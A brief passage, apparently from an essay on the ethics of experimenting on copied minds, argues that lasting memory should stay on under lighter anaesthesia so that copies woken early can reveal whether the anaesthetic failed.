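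Some experiments need a working brain, so the anaesthetic has to be lighter. In these, the experimenter should leave lasting memory on, wake some of the copies early and ask what they experienced. If the anaesthetic failed, turning memory off would spare a copy from remembering what it experienced, but it would also hide the failure, and the experimenter might use the same setting on the next copy.
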